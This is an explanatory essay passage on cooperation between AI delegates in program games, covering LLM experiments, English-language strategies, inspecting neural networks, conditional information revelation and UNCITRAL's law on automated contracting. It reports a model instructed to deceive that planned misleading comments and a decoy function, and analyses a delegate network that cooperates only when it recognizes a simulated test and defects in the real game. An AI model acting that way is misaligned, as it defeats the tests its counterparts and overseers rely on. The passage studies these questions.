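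In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could do better. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked models to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It still got 84% right when the researchers replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless ones, whereas renaming a single variable is enough to defeat an identical-text program.

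Weaker models needed to reason in writing before they answered. Mistral Small was right 80% of the time when it did this, but only 40% of the time when it didn't, which is worse than chance. Programs that act at random were harder for all the models to predict. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Accuracy of 88% would be enough for cooperation, by the same calculation used for a judge who sometimes misreads contracts. Suppose each player's program uses a language model to read the other's, and the model misjudges 12% of honest programs and 12% of dishonest ones. An honest player would then average 2.76 and a cheat 1.36. But the programs in the test came from a library, and nobody had written them to fool a language model. A cheat could try thousands of versions of a program on the same model and submit one that the model misreads.

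Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had a language model, Kimi K2, write the programs. In each of ten stages, two copies of the model wrote programs that played ten rounds against each other. Each copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing, and its new program could read the opponent's current code while playing. The experimenters told some copies to get the highest score, told others to do so cooperatively, and gave others permission to deceive.

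The deceptive copies took some advantage of the cooperative ones but didn't do substantially better than their opponents overall. One copy planned a program that would calculate its opponent's next move but look as if it followed a simple rule. The plan included misleading comments and a decoy function that would never run. The finished program had neither, and anyone reading its main loop could see the calculation.

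The programs also did most of their code reading in the first stage. After that, the model analyzed its opponent's record between stages and wrote programs that relied on what had happened in earlier rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, it settled on simple rules similar to tit for tat, which don't require access to the other player's code. The cooperation may therefore have come more from repeated play than from the programs' ability to read each other's code.

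The same doubt applies to their attempt to repair the identical-text program. They asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with *similar* code. The two programs in each pair were written separately, with no chance to agree on wording, and played 20 rounds. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. When both had cooperated in the previous round, they did so again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and playing tit for tat when the code comparison was inconclusive, and programs that did only this, without comparing code, would have cooperated too.

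Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations with all three kinds of goal. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive kind could take over, depending on the starting mixture. In a coin-collecting game, the plain score maximizers always won. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these results approximate program equilibria, but each population was stable only against the other two kinds, whereas a true program equilibrium must be stable against every possible program.

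In all these games, the experimenters ran the submitted code and carried out its moves. No player could display one program and run another.

### Strategies in ordinary English

If a language model will interpret the other side's program anyway, the players could describe their strategies in English. Glass tried this with a game in which one player reads the other's strategy, then decides whether to share a sum equally or keep it all. Every strategy played both roles against every other. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both texts and made the decision.

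Nine strategies took part. The most successful, Mirror, shared with any strategy that would share with it. Eight of the nine, including its own copy, shared with Mirror. The strategy that always kept the money came last and received money only from the strategy that always shared. Always sharing came second to last, because several strategies did not share with one that shared indiscriminately. A different set of entrants could have produced a different ranking.

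Wording matters less here than in a program game because a strategy can still work when paraphrased, but the language model reading it sometimes makes mistakes. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, the circularity of the earlier reciprocal promises also returns. The language model resolved it by choosing to share, and so acted as the mediator that Peters and Szentes wanted to avoid. Players therefore need to trust the model's judgment as well as the computer it runs on.

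### What inspection shows about a trained network

So far, the code that players inspected was short and readable. A language model is a neural network whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. A person who reads the weights learns almost nothing about what the model will do. The three methods for readable programs differ in how well they work on language models.

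Comparing text still works, since a computer can check whether two files of weights match. But two copies of the same model behave differently if Row tells hers to cooperate and Column tells his to cheat, so the comparison must also cover the instructions, the tools the model can use and anything stored in its memory. The comparison is also even more fragile than before, because a little extra training can change millions of weights without noticeably changing what the model does. Row can't rewrite her network to match Column's the way she could rename a variable in a program, so both would have to use the same published model with the same instructions.

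Proof works worst, because DUPOC would probably find no proof about the network and so would defect. Glass considers it hopeless in practice to verify an ordinary program written by an opponent, let alone a network. Players can, however, prove things about a small program placed around the network. This outer program could check the other side's code and control the disk, with the network only advising it. A proof that the outer program cooperates would then hold whatever the network advises. The drawback is that the network can't use its judgment on whether to cooperate, the one decision that matters.

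Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments suggest another way to get readable code, which is to have the network write an ordinary program that plays in its place. Players can then compare the program, test it and perhaps prove something about it, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't try formal proofs. This approach suits a decision that the network can plan in advance better than a long negotiation in which it must respond to things nobody foresaw.

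Simulation requires only a runnable copy of the other program, but even that may be hard to get. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that revealing a model's source code may be impractical. A company that has spent a fortune training a model won't give a rival the weights, though it might let the rival question the model and see its answers.

Duclaux and colleagues studied this kind of partial access. In their model, a program receives probabilities for which program the other player has submitted, rather than that program's code. The model is an ordinary program game if the probabilities always point to the right program, and the ordinary prisoner's dilemma if they reveal nothing. Between these extremes, they found that more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and that more cooperation emerged in simulated populations. Their experiments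 used short programs that search for proofs, so it isn't clear how far the result applies to networks.

Players might also know only how similar their delegates are. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, a 2026 study of language models, found that signals of similarity can induce cooperation. But similarity is weak evidence of a commitment, because two copies of the same model can have opposite instructions from their principals.

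### A delegate that recognizes tests

Simulation seems to be the most promising of the three methods for a network, but a capable network might detect the simulation from clues such as a wrong date, artificial-looking messages or the lack of a real disk.

Suppose Row submits Oesterheld's program with e = 0.1, so that it cooperates outright one time in ten and otherwise copies what Column's network does in a simulation. The network always defects in the real game. In a simulation, it cooperates if it recognizes the test and defects if it doesn't. The payoffs depend on how often it recognizes one:

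| Tests the network recognizes | Column's average payoff | Row's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.65 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 3.46 | 0.18 |
| All | 4 | 0 |

Column would get 3 by cooperating honestly, so it does better by cheating once the network recognizes more than about 63% of tests. However small Row makes e, Column still gains by cheating if the network recognizes more than two tests in three. These figures assume that the network never misclassifies the real game as a test. If it sometimes does, it cooperates in the real game and Column gains less.

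Row could try to make the tests more realistic. This is easy when the program being tested is short and takes only text as input, but hard when it is a network that can search the internet, recall events from last week and read the files on the disk.

Instead of running separate tests, the players could have a trusted computer run Column's network once, show the result to Row's program and carry it out. The network would gain nothing by recognizing a test, because the run that Row's program sees is the real one. This is equivalent to Column moving first, with Row publicly bound to match him. The computer must control the disks, and the method works for a single decision but not for a delegate that acts on its own for months.

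### Revealing a secret on conditions

Software delegates could also reveal secrets only under certain conditions, as DiGiovanni and Clifton propose in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*. Suppose Row and Column dispute something worth 10. If they fight, the winner takes the whole thing, and each loses 2. Row is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance, and only she knows which. Column can make one offer, and they fight if Row refuses it.

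A strong Row expects 6 from fighting, and a weak Row expects 0. If Column offers 6, both kinds accept and he keeps 4. If he offers almost nothing, a weak Row accepts and he keeps nearly 10, but a strong Row fights and he gets 0 on average. The low offer brings him about 5 on average, so he makes it, and they fight whenever Row is strong, which is half the time.

A strong Row could prevent the fight by showing Column her battle plans, but he could also learn from them how to beat her. If this cut her chance of winning to 30%, her expected payoff from fighting would be only 1, and he would offer her little more than that. She therefore keeps the plans secret.

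Suppose each side has a program that the other can inspect. Row's program hands over the plans only if Column's program will use them just to check her strength and then offer her 7. The two sides never fight, and a strong Row gets 7 instead of 6. Column gets 3 from a strong Row and nearly 10 from a weak one, or about 6.5 on average, compared with 5 before.

Column's program must delete the plans afterwards and have no way to pass them on to him. Row can check this if the program is short and runs on a computer they both trust. She would be unwise to show the plans to a neural network, because she can't tell from its weights what it would do with them.

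### Who answers for the software

Players who can't inspect a network can still check what it does. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that the other side can verify afterwards by watching the game. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Column can see when Row's network does something she ruled out, even if he doesn't understand the network. But he finds out only after the harm, so he needs a penalty he can enforce against somebody.

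A court can't usefully fine software, and it may be hard to show that the software did what its owner wanted. In a working paper, the United Nations body for international trade law (UNCITRAL, 2024) noted that people may be unable to explain what an AI system did or trace its output to the will of a particular party. This had raised doubts about whether contracts made by such systems were valid.

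UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) is meant to remove these doubts. It is a template that has no legal force in a country until that country adopts it. It covers any computer system that can act without human review or intervention, and UNCITRAL expressly includes systems that don't always give the same output. According to the UN Information Service (2024), it applies to AI, smart contracts and deals between machines. It also recognizes contracts written in computer code.

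When software makes or carries out a contract, the article on attribution treats this as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. Row therefore couldn't escape a deal by saying that her delegate made it without asking her. A separate article deals with unexpected actions. These could cause many disputes, since one delegate might find wording that leads another to accept terms its principal never wanted.

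The court would still have to establish what Row promised. If she promised that her disk would be open, the court would only have to look at the disk. If she promised to use a delegate with a matching objective, she might keep that promise and still leave Column with nothing because her delegate wrongly predicted that his would defect.
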